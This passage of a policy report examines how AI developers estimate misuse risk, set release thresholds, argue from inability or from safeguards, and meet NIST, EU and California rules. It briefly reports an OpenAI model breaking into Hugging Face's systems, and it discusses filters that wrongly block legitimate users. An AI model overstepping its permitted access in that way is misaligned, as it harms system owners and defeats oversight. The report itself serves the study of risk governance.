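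Experts can also be wrong about how much they know. The nine experts in the ransomware study varied widely in how much they widened their ranges when their answers were far from the group's, as might be expected of them. The correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and their distance from the group ran from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert apparently ignored the figure without AI and gave an estimate with AI that was a third of it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. An assessor can catch mistakes like these by asking for reasons as well as numbers. Agreement between estimates can also mislead, especially when they come from five versions of the same language model.

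### Outcomes too rare for data

There are records of past ransomware attacks, but no useful record of terrorists using AI to start a pandemic. The absence of past cases is weak evidence about the risk, because such a disaster would be rare and capable models did not exist until recently.

Breaking the scenario into steps helps because some steps have happened before, even if the whole scenario has not. Records might show how often people try to buy restricted materials, and trials can show how often novices complete laboratory tasks. Experts then have to estimate the rest. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert judgment to estimate the risks of nuclear plants.

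This is harder for AI than for a nuclear plant. According to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), an engineer can divide a power system into generators, transformers and breakers with known failure rates, but can't divide a neural network into parts like that. A model's behaviour also changes when somebody retrains it. Assessors who use the paper's framework instead start from what the system can do, what it knows, what its surroundings allow it to do, and which parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forwards from the system to possible harms and backwards from harms to the system. They then estimate likelihood and severity, record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate, and combine the results in a report card.

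Wisakanto and colleagues recommend using broad bands for these estimates, such as orders of magnitude, where data are scarce. For example, an assessor might estimate that the yearly chance of an attack is between 0.1% and 1% and that it would kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people. These bands are easier to defend than point estimates such as 0.4% and 3,200, but the range widens when they are multiplied. Here, the expected number of deaths is between one and 100 a year. With five bands, each spanning a factor of ten, the highest possible product is 100,000 times the lowest. Bands can therefore distinguish catastrophic harm from minor harm, but they will rarely show which of two similar models is safer.

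Severity is also hard to estimate when a few events do most of the damage. Suppose 99 attacks in 100 cost $1 million each and the other costs $1 billion. The average is about $11 million, but an expert who pictures a typical attack will say $1 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which asks experts about averages, probably handles such extremes badly, and they suggest modelling them separately.

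They also note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that the harm exceeds a certain amount. In the illustrative example, the chance that the yearly loss exceeds $100 million is about 4% if the factors are independent and 22% if they move together perfectly. This probability is more informative about disasters than an average is, but it is just as sensitive to the assumed dependence between the factors.

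### Whether the numbers give false precision

The $103 million figure combines guesses about criminals with guesses about what can be learned from hacking puzzles, and for this table a language model supplied the second kind. Readers may reasonably assume that the figure was measured. The appendix to the ransomware study gives its 5th percentile to a hundredth of a cent, as $8,803,585.3608. People tend to repeat the middle figure and forget the range. A developer that wants a reassuring result can get one by making four or five inputs slightly more favourable, without any of them being obviously wrong.

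Murray and colleagues reply that publishing numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree. Two assessors who both call a risk "moderate" may have losses of $1 million and $1 billion in mind. If one writes 200 attempts per gang and the other thinks 50 is more realistic, they can investigate that difference. Refusing to give numbers doesn't avoid the judgment either, because a company that releases a model has decided the harm is acceptable, whether or not it has estimated that harm.

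This is a good argument for showing the calculation, but it doesn't make the total reliable. Murray and colleagues accept this and advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. Comparisons within one model are more reliable, since many errors affect both sides equally. For example, halving the number of gangs halves the estimated loss both with and without AI, so the ratio stays the same. Researchers can also use the model to find which uncertain input matters most, and so decide what to study next.

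Standard methods would make the totals easier to compare, but none exist yet. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" methods of risk modelling and estimation but doesn't define them. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and report no consensus on what these methods are. Two developers could therefore follow the Code carefully and reach very different estimates from the same evidence.

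Rounding removes the most obvious false precision. The company in the example could report a median loss of "about $2 million a year" and a 95th percentile of "roughly $80 million to $1 billion, depending on how closely the factors are linked", with the five inputs listed underneath. The company needs a better estimate only if it would make different decisions at the two ends of that range. In that case, the most useful next step is to study how the factors are linked, because that accounts for most of the difference between the two ends.

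## Deciding on release and keeping use within the assumptions

To decide whether to release a model, a developer needs both an estimate of harm and a limit on the harm it will accept. It should set that limit before seeing any test results. Otherwise, a company that has already spent heavily on a model will be tempted to accept whatever level of harm the tests find.

Developers rarely state this limit as an amount of harm. Most use capability thresholds because abilities are easier to test than harm, but every threshold depends on an unstated estimate of harm. A company that sets its threshold at solving 60% of a set of hacking tasks should be able to explain what attackers could do with a model that scores 60%, and why that would cause too much harm without safeguards.

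The developer can release a model that is comfortably below the threshold. If the model is above it, the developer can release it to the users and for the purposes that tested safeguards cover. A developer without good evidence for its safeguards should delay release, and should refuse any form of release that no available safeguard could make acceptable.

### The thresholds that companies use

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The second covers novel weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model crosses this threshold if it can "functionally substitute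 for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier.

Anthropic illustrates the second threshold with a team that has, for example, millions of dollars and some recent PhDs. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The policy suggests using a fixed baseline for this comparison, a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

OpenAI rates dangerous abilities as High or Critical under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). According to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical in hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets, given "only a high level desired goal".

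Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it pairs them with early-warning tests, which should raise an alert before a model reaches a level.

Words such as "significantly" and "many" leave a lot to judgment. The threshold may also be too high. The critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's High level for hacking requires automation, although AI might help human attackers enormously before it could replace them.

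Companies also revise their thresholds. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026 and changed the novel-weapons threshold in May to match the threat more closely. OpenAI is rewriting its whole framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A revision may well improve the policy, but outsiders should check whether the company made it before or after seeing results for the model being assessed.

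### Arguing that the model lacks the ability

A developer that finds its model below a threshold is making an argument from inability. Engineers call a structured argument of this kind, with evidence for each claim, a safety case. For the five criminals in the ransom example, it would go like this:

1. The group needs to break into the business's network and rarely manages this without help.
2. The test tasks are no harder than a real break-in.
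3. The testers put in at least as much skill, money and time as the group could.
4. The model failed often enough to exclude any success rate that would matter.
5. Better tools will not close the remaining gap during the period covered.

If any of these claims is false, the conclusion no longer follows. NIST advises red teams that use substitute tasks to choose ones at least as easy as the real outcome, because failing an easier task is more convincing evidence. It also recommends a larger safety margin when a risk is more severe or less certain.

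A great advantage of an argument from inability is that it does not depend on controlling users. If testers have retrained the model as hard as an attacker could and it still can't carry out the harmful task, it makes little difference whether the attacker has an account or a copy of the weights. This is why the argument mattered so much for the release of gpt-oss.

However, the developer has to show that the model lacks the dangerous capability. Failing to find proof of the capability is not enough. In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began requiring a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Similarly, OpenAI tightened its controls on its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out that the model was at the Critical level.

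### Arguing from safeguards

Once a model has the ability, the developer has to argue that attackers can't get at it:

1. The developer has listed every route by which the assumed attacker could reach the ability, including reworded prompts, retraining services, extra accounts, stolen logins, stolen weights and dishonest employees.
2. A safeguard covers each route.
3. Testers with at least the attacker's resources tried to defeat the safeguards, and succeeded so rarely that the remaining harm is acceptable.
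4. If a safeguard fails later, the developer will notice and respond before an attacker can finish.

It is harder to show that safeguards will stop an attacker than to show that the model lacks an ability he needs. One missing ability may be enough to stop him, but safeguards may fail if they leave a single route open. A developer should therefore not rely on a safeguard until someone has seriously tried to break it. NIST asks for a red team that is independent of the developer, has no incentive to fail, and knows at least as much about the safeguards as an attacker would. It also suggests finding the lowest level of access at which the team succeeds.

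How good the evidence has to be is still unsettled. Anthropic used to list the controls that each level of ability would require. It now considers such lists too rigid for future models and asks for "a strong argument" instead, but acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as one. "OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework" likewise says that the level of assurance required of OpenAI's safeguards is very unclear.

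Refusal rates are the easiest evidence to collect and the easiest to misread. In tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited hacking requests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. Suppose that an attacker gets useful help on the other 8.5% of attempts, that attempts are independent, and that the developer closes his account after half of his refused attempts. His chance of getting help before he loses the account is

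$$\frac{0.085}{1 - 0.915 \times 0.5} \approx 0.16.$$

His chance rises to 57% with five accounts, and without monitoring he can keep trying until he succeeds. The developer therefore needs to know how quickly it closes accounts and how easily people can open new ones, as well as how often the model refuses.

Strict safeguards burden honest users. Suppose a service receives ten million requests a day, 100 of them malicious. A filter that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others will block 95 malicious requests and about 50,000 legitimate ones. Security researchers will be affected most, because their work looks most like an attack. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned Astra's safeguards might flag legitimate activity. Vetted access partly solves this problem, since a developer can relax the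 filters for people it has checked.

### What the rules ask of developers

NIST's draft has seven objectives: identify possible misuse, plan how to manage it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before deployment, monitor and respond to misuse, and disclose what the developer has done. NIST asks developers who can't manage the risk adequately to consider changing or delaying deployment.

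The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, asks developers to write scenarios for each systemic risk and to define measurable tiers, based mainly on capability. At least one tier must lie above what the model can already do, so that the developer always has a next threshold. The developer must carry out a full assessment before putting the model on the market and may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. The developer's safety margin must allow for later improvements to the model, weak elicitation of its capabilities, and safeguards that fail.

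Developers that sign the Code must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. This is sensible because safeguards take time to build. OpenAI had to pause some of its work on Astra in August because its security controls were not yet strict enough for a model that might be Critical.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to publish a summary of their risk assessment when they release a new frontier model. Part of the law's definition of a catastrophe is that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A thousand separate ransom attacks costing $2 million each would do $2 billion of damage in total, but none of them would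 meet that threshold.

Neither the Code nor SB 53 sets its own capability threshold. This is partly because company frameworks came first and served as a foundation for the laws, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. OpenAI has since written another document explaining how its practices fit both sets of rules, and it says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

| Rules | Status | What would stop a release |
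|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1 | Voluntary draft | The developer's judgment that it can't manage the risk |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | A risk the developer finds unacceptable by its own criteria |
| SB 53 | Binding on large developers | Nothing directly, but the developer must follow its own framework |
| Anthropic's policy | Company commitment | A promise to delay in two situations; otherwise management's judgment |
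| OpenAI's framework | Company commitment | Safeguards that do not "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Company commitment | An internal body's rejection of the safety case |

In every row, the developer sets the limit or decides whether the model is within it, though the EU's AI Office receives a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The office can give a developer acting in good faith up to 15 more business days to submit it if the developer promptly sends an interim report.

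Anthropic weakened its commitment in February 2026, when it dropped the unconditional promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company argued that if one careful developer pauses, the least careful ones will set the pace of development.

Anthropic's current policy commits it to delay only when it has a clear lead over its competitors, or when all competitors with comparable models have strong safety measures. Both commitments apply only to models that cross a separate threshold for automating AI research. A model could therefore cross both weapons thresholds without requiring Anthropic to delay, though Anthropic could still choose to do so and plans to keep safeguards in place.

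The argument about competitors is reasonable if they really would carry on, but every company can make it about the others. As a partial check, Anthropic's policy requires both the company's board and a separate oversight trust to approve the risk report when a comparison with other developers plays a major part in a decision to proceed.

### Three decisions in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive security work, because the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, so the decision rested on the company's judgment. This shows that a developer can act sensibly on a risk that its thresholds don't cover. But outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the policy, and they can't use it to hold Anthropic to the same standard next time.

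OpenAI's decision on Astra followed its framework more closely. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework then required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stricter isolation of the model and a two-week pause in some training. The pause was also a response to another OpenAI model breaking into Hugging Face's systems.

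OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and confirmed the Critical rating. At first, only a handful of partners had access to its most advanced hacking abilities. According to Fortune (2026), a spokesperson said OpenAI wanted to help companies prevent attacks without empowering attackers. Fortune also reports that OpenAI sees defensive security as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to release the model as well as a safety reason to limit access to it.

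OpenAI released the model generally but limited access to this ability. The public version's safety against misuse therefore depends heavily on refusals, filters and monitoring. OpenAI had less than four weeks between its first warning and the release to strengthen these safeguards, which is little time to find out how well they withstand patient attackers.

Anthropic judged in September 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 had passed its first chemical and biological threshold but not the second. At the first threshold, the policy calls for ASL-3 protections, which include filters that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security for the model's weights. Anthropic could therefore release Opus 5.5 generally by arguing that its safeguards adequately limited the risk from ordinary chemical and biological weapons, and that the model lacked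 the ability to provide the help with novel ones that would pass the second threshold.

If a model passed the second threshold, Anthropic's own plans would change less than one might expect. The company would extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of request and advise governments on detecting the threat. For the industry as a whole, it recommends stronger safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat reliably, but it does not promise to meet that standard on its own. When a model is described as "below the next threshold", it helps to check what the developer would do differently if it were above.

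### Conditions that keep the assumptions true

The soundness of a release decision depends on the envelope used to assess the model. As in planning law, the terms of release should permit only what the assessor assessed. Each condition of release should keep at least one of the envelope's parameters within its limit.

| Condition of release | Parameter it holds in place | With open weights |
|---|---|---|
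| Identity checks and closing accounts | Form of access and, partly, the threat actor | Lost |
| Filters and monitoring | Safeguards counted | Lost |
| Training the model to refuse | Safeguards counted | Remains until someone removes it |
| No retraining, or screened retraining | Changes users can make | Lost |
| Limits on built-in tools | Tools | Lost |
| Spending caps for each customer | Computing budget | Lost |
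| Protecting the weights from theft | Form of access | Pointless |
| A date for reassessment, with power to withdraw | Period covered | The date remains, but the power is lost |

No condition fully controls the threat actor, and limits on tools are weak when customers can connect the model to their own software.

Before releasing open weights, a developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data and use training methods that make refusals harder to remove, both of which NIST suggests. It can also offer the model through a hosted service first, monitor its use, and publish the weights only if the results are reassuring. After release, the developer can do little more than ask hosting platforms to take down versions that people have altered for misuse.

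Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures of this kind. Depending on the type of risk, between 51% and 84% agreed that filtering would be effective, and between 70% and 86% agreed that risk assessment before release would be. At least 91% thought each measure was technically feasible. These figures reflect opinions rather than measured effects, and only 7.9% of the experts came from industry. The experts were asked to assume that the law required each measure and that competent regulators oversaw it, but most developers face weaker requirements and oversight than that.

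"OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework" argues that misuse of hosted models is relatively low-stakes, since small misuses will probably be discovered before large ones and the developer can then withdraw the model. This is persuasive for fraud and most hacking, where criminals start small and repeat what works, but less so for a biological weapon, because the first successful misuse could itself be catastrophic.

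### Events that should reopen the assessment

The developer should write down in advance what would make it assess the model again. Under the Code, it has to state the conditions in which its reasons for proceeding would no longer hold, and update its report if one of them occurs. The main ones are:

- New tools. If attackers can connect the model to software that the testers did not have, the testers should repeat the tasks where that software might help.
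- Better elicitation. Someone may publish a prompting method that doubles the model's score, or a price cut may let $20,000 buy three times as many attempts. Either could use up the safety margin.
- Wider access. Adding customers, a retraining service or downloadable weights creates a new envelope, which needs its own assessment.
- A failed safeguard. If somebody publishes a way round the filters or steals a login, the developer should stop counting that safeguard until it has fixed and retested it.
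- Observed misuse. Even a failed attempt is evidence of who the attackers are and how they work, which the assessor previously had to guess.

When the developer itself changes the model, the Code requires it to finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Even without such an event, developers must update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

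New test results can also be a reason to reopen an assessment. Three months after GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI reported that the model had succeeded on "Zero Energy". OpenAI had already rated the model Critical, so the result does not change the rating, but it clarifies what an attacker would gain if the safeguards failed.

A trigger achieves little if nobody has to act on it. OpenAI's monitoring of its own research is a useful example, although it covers misbehavior by models rather than by customers. If the teams on call can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under a similar rule for misuse, designated people could close an account or switch off a feature, and would do so by default when unsure. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

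### Deciding on the three release plans

The company with the programming model can now choose between vetted access, public hosted access and open weights. Suppose the model showed far too little ability in the chemical-weapon tests to be a concern, so the decision depends on ransom attacks. Before testing, the company decided that its 95th-percentile estimate of the losses the model would add for victims must not exceed $50 million a year, even if the factors in the estimate are moderately linked.

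Without safeguards, the model would add $1.2 million a year in losses in the central estimate under either plan, so any difference between the plans must come from safeguards the company has tested. The company recruited 20 small teams with the skills and budget of the criminal group and had them try to misuse the public service. Five teams got useful help before the company closed their accounts. For the vetted plan, records of stolen logins at similar firms suggest that about one group in 20 would gain access. All these figures are invented, and the table assumes that the model accounts for the same share of losses throughout the range.

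| Plan | Groups that get help | Added yearly loss, central estimate | 95th percentile, factors independent | 95th percentile, factors moderately linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted users | 1 in 20 | $60,000 | $2.4 million | $35 million |
| Public hosted access | 5 in 20 | $300,000 | $12 million | $175 million |
| Open weights | 20 in 20 | $1.2 million | $48 million | $700 million |

The company releases the model to the 200 vetted security firms for six months. These firms have the most to gain, because they can use it to find flaws in their clients' systems before criminals do. But the margin is thin, because the plan would exceed the limit if more than about one group in 14 could steal a login. The company therefore requires physical security keys, caps each firm's spending, and treats even one stolen login as a reason to reopen the assessment.

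The company delays public access because the safeguards would have to stop about 93% of groups, but they stopped only 75% of the test teams. To show with 95% confidence that improved safeguards meet this standard, the company would need to test at least 41 teams, and the safeguards would have to stop all of them. The company could also study how closely the factors are linked, since the plan would pass easily if the factors were independent.

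The company refuses to publish the weights because the plan to publish them stays within the limit only if the factors are independent, and then by just $2 million. The estimate also leaves out richer attackers and any improvement in tools over the three years the plan must cover. If another developer releases an equally capable open model, the company can reassess the plan against that baseline, but it should also report the change since a fixed date.

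After six months the company has to assess the vetted release again, even if no firm has lost a login. By then some of the 200 firms will probably have found ways to get more out of the model than its testers did.

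## What assessing a specific use finds that this method misses

Suppose the company in the example improves its safeguards and opens its model to the public. A software firm builds the model into a homework helper for schools, and a university chemistry laboratory uses it to plan experiments. The company has studied how much the model would help criminals hold a business to ransom, but neither customer will learn much from that study about what could go wrong in a classroom or a laboratory.

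A context-specific assessment covers one identified use of a model, including its users, data, affected people and surrounding controls. Safety engineers usually work this way. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety and gives the example of self-driving cars, which engineers assess for particular roads, speed limits and weather. The paper uses "upstream" safety for work on a model's dangers beyond any specific application, which includes most testing for worst-case misuse.

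### What EU law asks for

The EU's AI Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a deployer. Article 27, which the website RGPD reproduces in *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system before they first use it. They include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to set certain insurance premiums. The assessment has six parts:

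1. the process in which the deployer will use the system, and its intended purpose;
2. how long and how often the deployer will use it;
3. the groups of people it is likely to affect;
4. the specific harms those people risk;
5. how humans will oversee it;
6. what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

The duty has not started yet. According to Aona AI's *AI Impact Assessment Template*, it applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems on the Act's high-risk list, and the EU's AI Office is still developing the official questionnaire.

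Other bodies have already published templates. The Catalan Data Protection Authority's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025) describes one with three phases: planning and scoping, data collection and risk analysis, and risk management. Digital Policy Alert's *Catalan Data Protection Authority launched model for developing Artificial Intelligence solutions* reports that the template comes with four worked cases, one of them a learning analytics platform. The Croatian and Basque data protection authorities have adopted it, so other regulators seem to find it usable. The Catalan authority's own praise is weaker evidence, since it was applying for an award.

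The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights have developed a longer procedure. ECNL's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* adds an explicit decision on whether to deploy, monitoring afterwards, and consultation with affected people throughout. The AI Act encourages consultation but doesn't require it. Public authorities must publish a summary of their results, but banks and insurers don't have to. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025) warns deployers against treating the assessment as a checklist or using it to justify a decision they have already made.

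Article 27 has no separate heading for data or for deliberate abuse. For data, deployers can refer to the data protection assessment that EU privacy law may already require of them, but they have nothing similar for abuse. An assessor who starts from the intended purpose and follows the six parts literally could easily overlook bullying or stolen logins, so it is sensible to add abuse as a separate step.

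### The same model in two places

Here is how the two customers might fill in such an assessment. The details are invented.

| Step | Homework helper | Laboratory planning tool |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Explain exercises without giving the answers | Propose experiments and order the materials |
| Users | Pupils aged 11 to 16 | Chemists, students and visiting researchers |
| People affected | Pupils, classmates they write about, parents, teachers | Laboratory staff, cleaners, people in nearby buildings |
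| Data | Homework, and whatever pupils reveal about their lives | Unpublished procedures, stock lists, supplier accounts |
| Controls | Filters, a teacher's dashboard, school rules | A safety officer's approval, spending limits, locked stores |
| Likely abuse | Cheating, insults about classmates, sharing logins | Private orders, copying unpublished results, stolen logins |

When describing the purpose, the assessor should list the decisions that the model's output will influence. A helper that only explains exercises may not count as high-risk under the AI Act, but one that also marks pupils' work probably does if the school uses the marks to decide what they study next. The laboratory's tool is probably not on the high-risk list, so the laboratory would have to assess it voluntarily, even though a mistake there could do much more harm.

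The people affected are often not users. A pupil might ask the helper to write a cruel poem about a classmate who has never used it. The classmate can't complain through a button inside the product, so the school needs to give her another way.

Assessors should be most sceptical about controls. Suppose the school says that teachers will check the model's answers. If 30 pupils in a class each ask five questions in an evening, the teacher will have 150 answers to check, which would take an hour and a quarter every night at 30 seconds each. No teacher will do this for long, so the assessor should count only the checks a teacher will realistically do, such as reading a few conversations that the software has flagged.

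The assessor can then estimate ordinary errors. If 10,000 pupils ask five questions a week for 36 weeks, the model will give 1.8 million answers a year. An error rate of 2% means 36,000 misleading answers. The average may also hide a difference between groups. If the rate is 6% for the tenth of pupils who are still learning the language of instruction, it is about 1.6% for everyone else, so the pupils who most need help get wrong answers nearly four times as often. Nobody intends these errors, so a test for misuse would not reveal them.

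### What each method misses

Some hazards appear in both assessments. For example, a chemist who asks the laboratory tool for a poison concerns both the model's developer and the laboratory. Many other hazards are likely to appear in only one.

| Hazard | Worst-case misuse assessment | Context-specific assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals steal the model's weights and retrain it for ransom attacks | Finds it | Misses it, because the criminals use neither product |
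| An attacker divides a project among several products so that each request looks harmless | Can find it | Misses it, because each deployer has only its own records |
| Pupils learning the language get worse explanations | Misses it, because nobody is misusing the model | Finds it |
| A pupil gets help writing insults about a classmate | Probably leaves it out as minor | Finds it |
| A student scales up a reaction on the model's advice, and it overheats | Excludes accidents | Finds it |
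| A thief uses the laboratory's login to order restricted materials | Misses it if the testers assumed no ordering account | Finds it |

A school can't do much about the first two hazards. It has no way to test whether a model can break into a company network, and no reason to try. Even if thousands of deployers each carefully assessed their own product, none would be responsible for an attacker who used several products or downloaded the model directly.

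However, a developer trying to find the school's hazards in advance would have to guess the pupils' ages, their languages and how much time their teachers have. It would have to make similar guesses for every other product anyone might build, which is the problem that led to the envelope.

### When a deployment falls outside the envelope

A worst-case assessment puts an upper limit on the harm from a particular deployment only for the kinds of harm the assessor considered, and only if the deployment's conditions fall within the range the assessment covered. A deployer can use a model outside that range without changing the model.

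The laboratory's tool is an example. Suppose the company assumed that an attacker would have to find his own materials and do his own chemistry. It gave him a 20% chance of getting a usable plan from the model, then a 5% chance of obtaining the materials, then a 10% chance of carrying out the plan. His overall chance of success is

$$0.2 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.001,$$

or one in a thousand. The laboratory then connects the model to its supplier account and to a robot that mixes chemicals. An outsider with a stolen login can now place orders in the laboratory's name and have the robot do the work. If this raises his chances at the last two steps to 60% and 80%, his overall chance becomes

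$$0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.096.$$

He is 96 times as likely to succeed, although the model's plan is no better than before. If the safety officer stops 95% of suspicious orders, his chance falls to about 0.5%, which is still nearly five times the company's estimate. (All these probabilities are invented.)

The supplier account gives the model authority to do things in the laboratory's name that a stranger couldn't do, and the robot gives it a tool. Access to data can have a similar effect. A developer might remove dangerous chemistry from the model's training text, and a laboratory might then connect the model to an archive that contains the same material. The developer's tests would be accurate for the model alone, but not for the model connected to the archive.

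An envelope that allowed for any tool, account or archive would be too wide to be useful. A company that hosts its model would do better to require customers to get approval before they connect the model to laboratory equipment or let it spend money. The company could then test those combinations separately.

### The claim that safety is not a property of a model

Some critics think assessors should not start from the model at all. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, it is meaningless to ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

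Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email to get someone to open a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. The harm comes from the attachment, which the model never receives. A model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, which would stop honest customers from using it for routine work.

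Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about biology. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about general biology, so a model that never helped one would have to refuse to help with nearly all bioengineering. They also point out that propagandists don't need false statements. They cite research in which true but misleading material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false material did. A propagandist could ask a model for accurate summaries and add the misleading context himself.

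They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners. They would still have testers attack models, but the goal would be to warn defenders early about what attackers can do. They want outsiders to lead this work because a developer has little reason to build the most powerful attack it can. If the attack works and can't be prevented, the developer has to admit that it is knowingly releasing a model people can use for attacks.

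OpenAI's study of gpt-oss partly addresses the concern about incentives, but that concern remains reasonable because the researchers did not try everything a well-funded attacker could.

The larger claim weakens the case for worst-case assessment less than it first appears to. An envelope specifies context, though broadly, and an assessor who writes one has accepted that the model's abilities alone don't determine the harm. The critics are right about developers who call a model safe because it refused dangerous requests in testing, without saying for whom it is safe. The phishing example is also a good reason not to rely on refusals when the harmful part of a task happens elsewhere.

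### Whether catastrophe crowds out common harms

Researchers who take a sociotechnical approach, which studies AI as part of society, also think evaluators should look at how people and institutions use a model as well as at what it produces. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a classification that separates these levels. Testers can measure whether a model's answers contain stereotypes without knowing where anyone will use it, but somebody has to study a real use, such as hiring, to find out whether those stereotypes lead to discrimination.

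Hugging Face objected to the EU's Code of Practice that developers who concentrate on pandemics and cyberattacks may neglect harms that happen every day. To see what developers report, Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 183 post-release evaluations. They scored them on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of people who prepare data or moderate content. They also interviewed developers.

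The developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined in areas such as bias and environmental impact. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. But outsiders can't fill every gap, because only the developer can say authoritatively where its training data came from or what it paid for.

Part of the contrast may come from how the researchers chose their material. They searched for outside papers by subject and kept only peer-reviewed ones, while a developer's release report has to cover everything about a model. A specialised academic paper on bias should be expected to cover bias more thoroughly than a release report does.

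The study also can't show that attention to catastrophe caused the decline. The researchers excluded most joint evaluations with bodies such as AISI and METR because these mainly covered other subjects, such as biosecurity, so they did not measure whether work on one kind of risk grew as work on the other shrank. Their interviews suggest a different explanation, that developers give these disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators want them. If so, a company that stopped testing for biological weapons might not spend the savings on testing for bias.

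The decline is a problem whatever its cause. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also finds that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on tests of responsible AI, even though documented incidents are increasing. Even good reporting of these results would not replace assessing the homework helper, because Reuel and colleagues studied evaluations of models apart from any particular use. They point out that developers often lack the knowledge to evaluate each use themselves.

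### Replies to the critics

In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the product or its surroundings. He objects to blanket statements that exclude either. Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions themselves. They consider it important to train models to refuse to make sexual images of children, because such images are harmful however they are used.

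Some abilities are also dangerous in many settings. A model that can find unknown flaws in software can do so inside a homework helper, a programming tool or a customer-service chatbot, unless something stops it. It makes more sense for one developer to test this thoroughly than for thousands of schools and shops to try. Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments apply better to a model that supplies text than to one that carries out an attack. An agent that breaks into a network has to examine the network, so it has far more information about what it is doing than a model asked to write one email, though that information may not show whether the network's owner agreed.

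When a model's weights are open, there may be no deployer to ask besides the user. A school that downloads the model can assess its own use, but a criminal who downloads it won't answer questions about his. The developer's assessment before release may be the only one that covers the criminal's use.

Dean Ball makes a different objection, about cost. In *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, written after the November 2024 US election, he argues that use-by-use assessments suit older systems built for a single decision. A bank that trains a model to predict who will repay a loan knows the model's purpose, and the project is already slow and expensive, so extra paperwork does little harm.

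He contrasts this with a dentist who asks a general-purpose model to help with invoices. Within a minute the model has automated the paperwork, predicted patients' future dental needs and proposed new prices, which could affect some groups of patients more than others. Under state laws such as Colorado's, which Ball criticises, the dentist would probably have to describe the model's purpose and intended uses before going ahead. But she doesn't yet know how she wants to use it, and she can't find out without trying it. He expects such laws to make businesses centralise decisions about AI, monitor their employees and stick to outdated plans.

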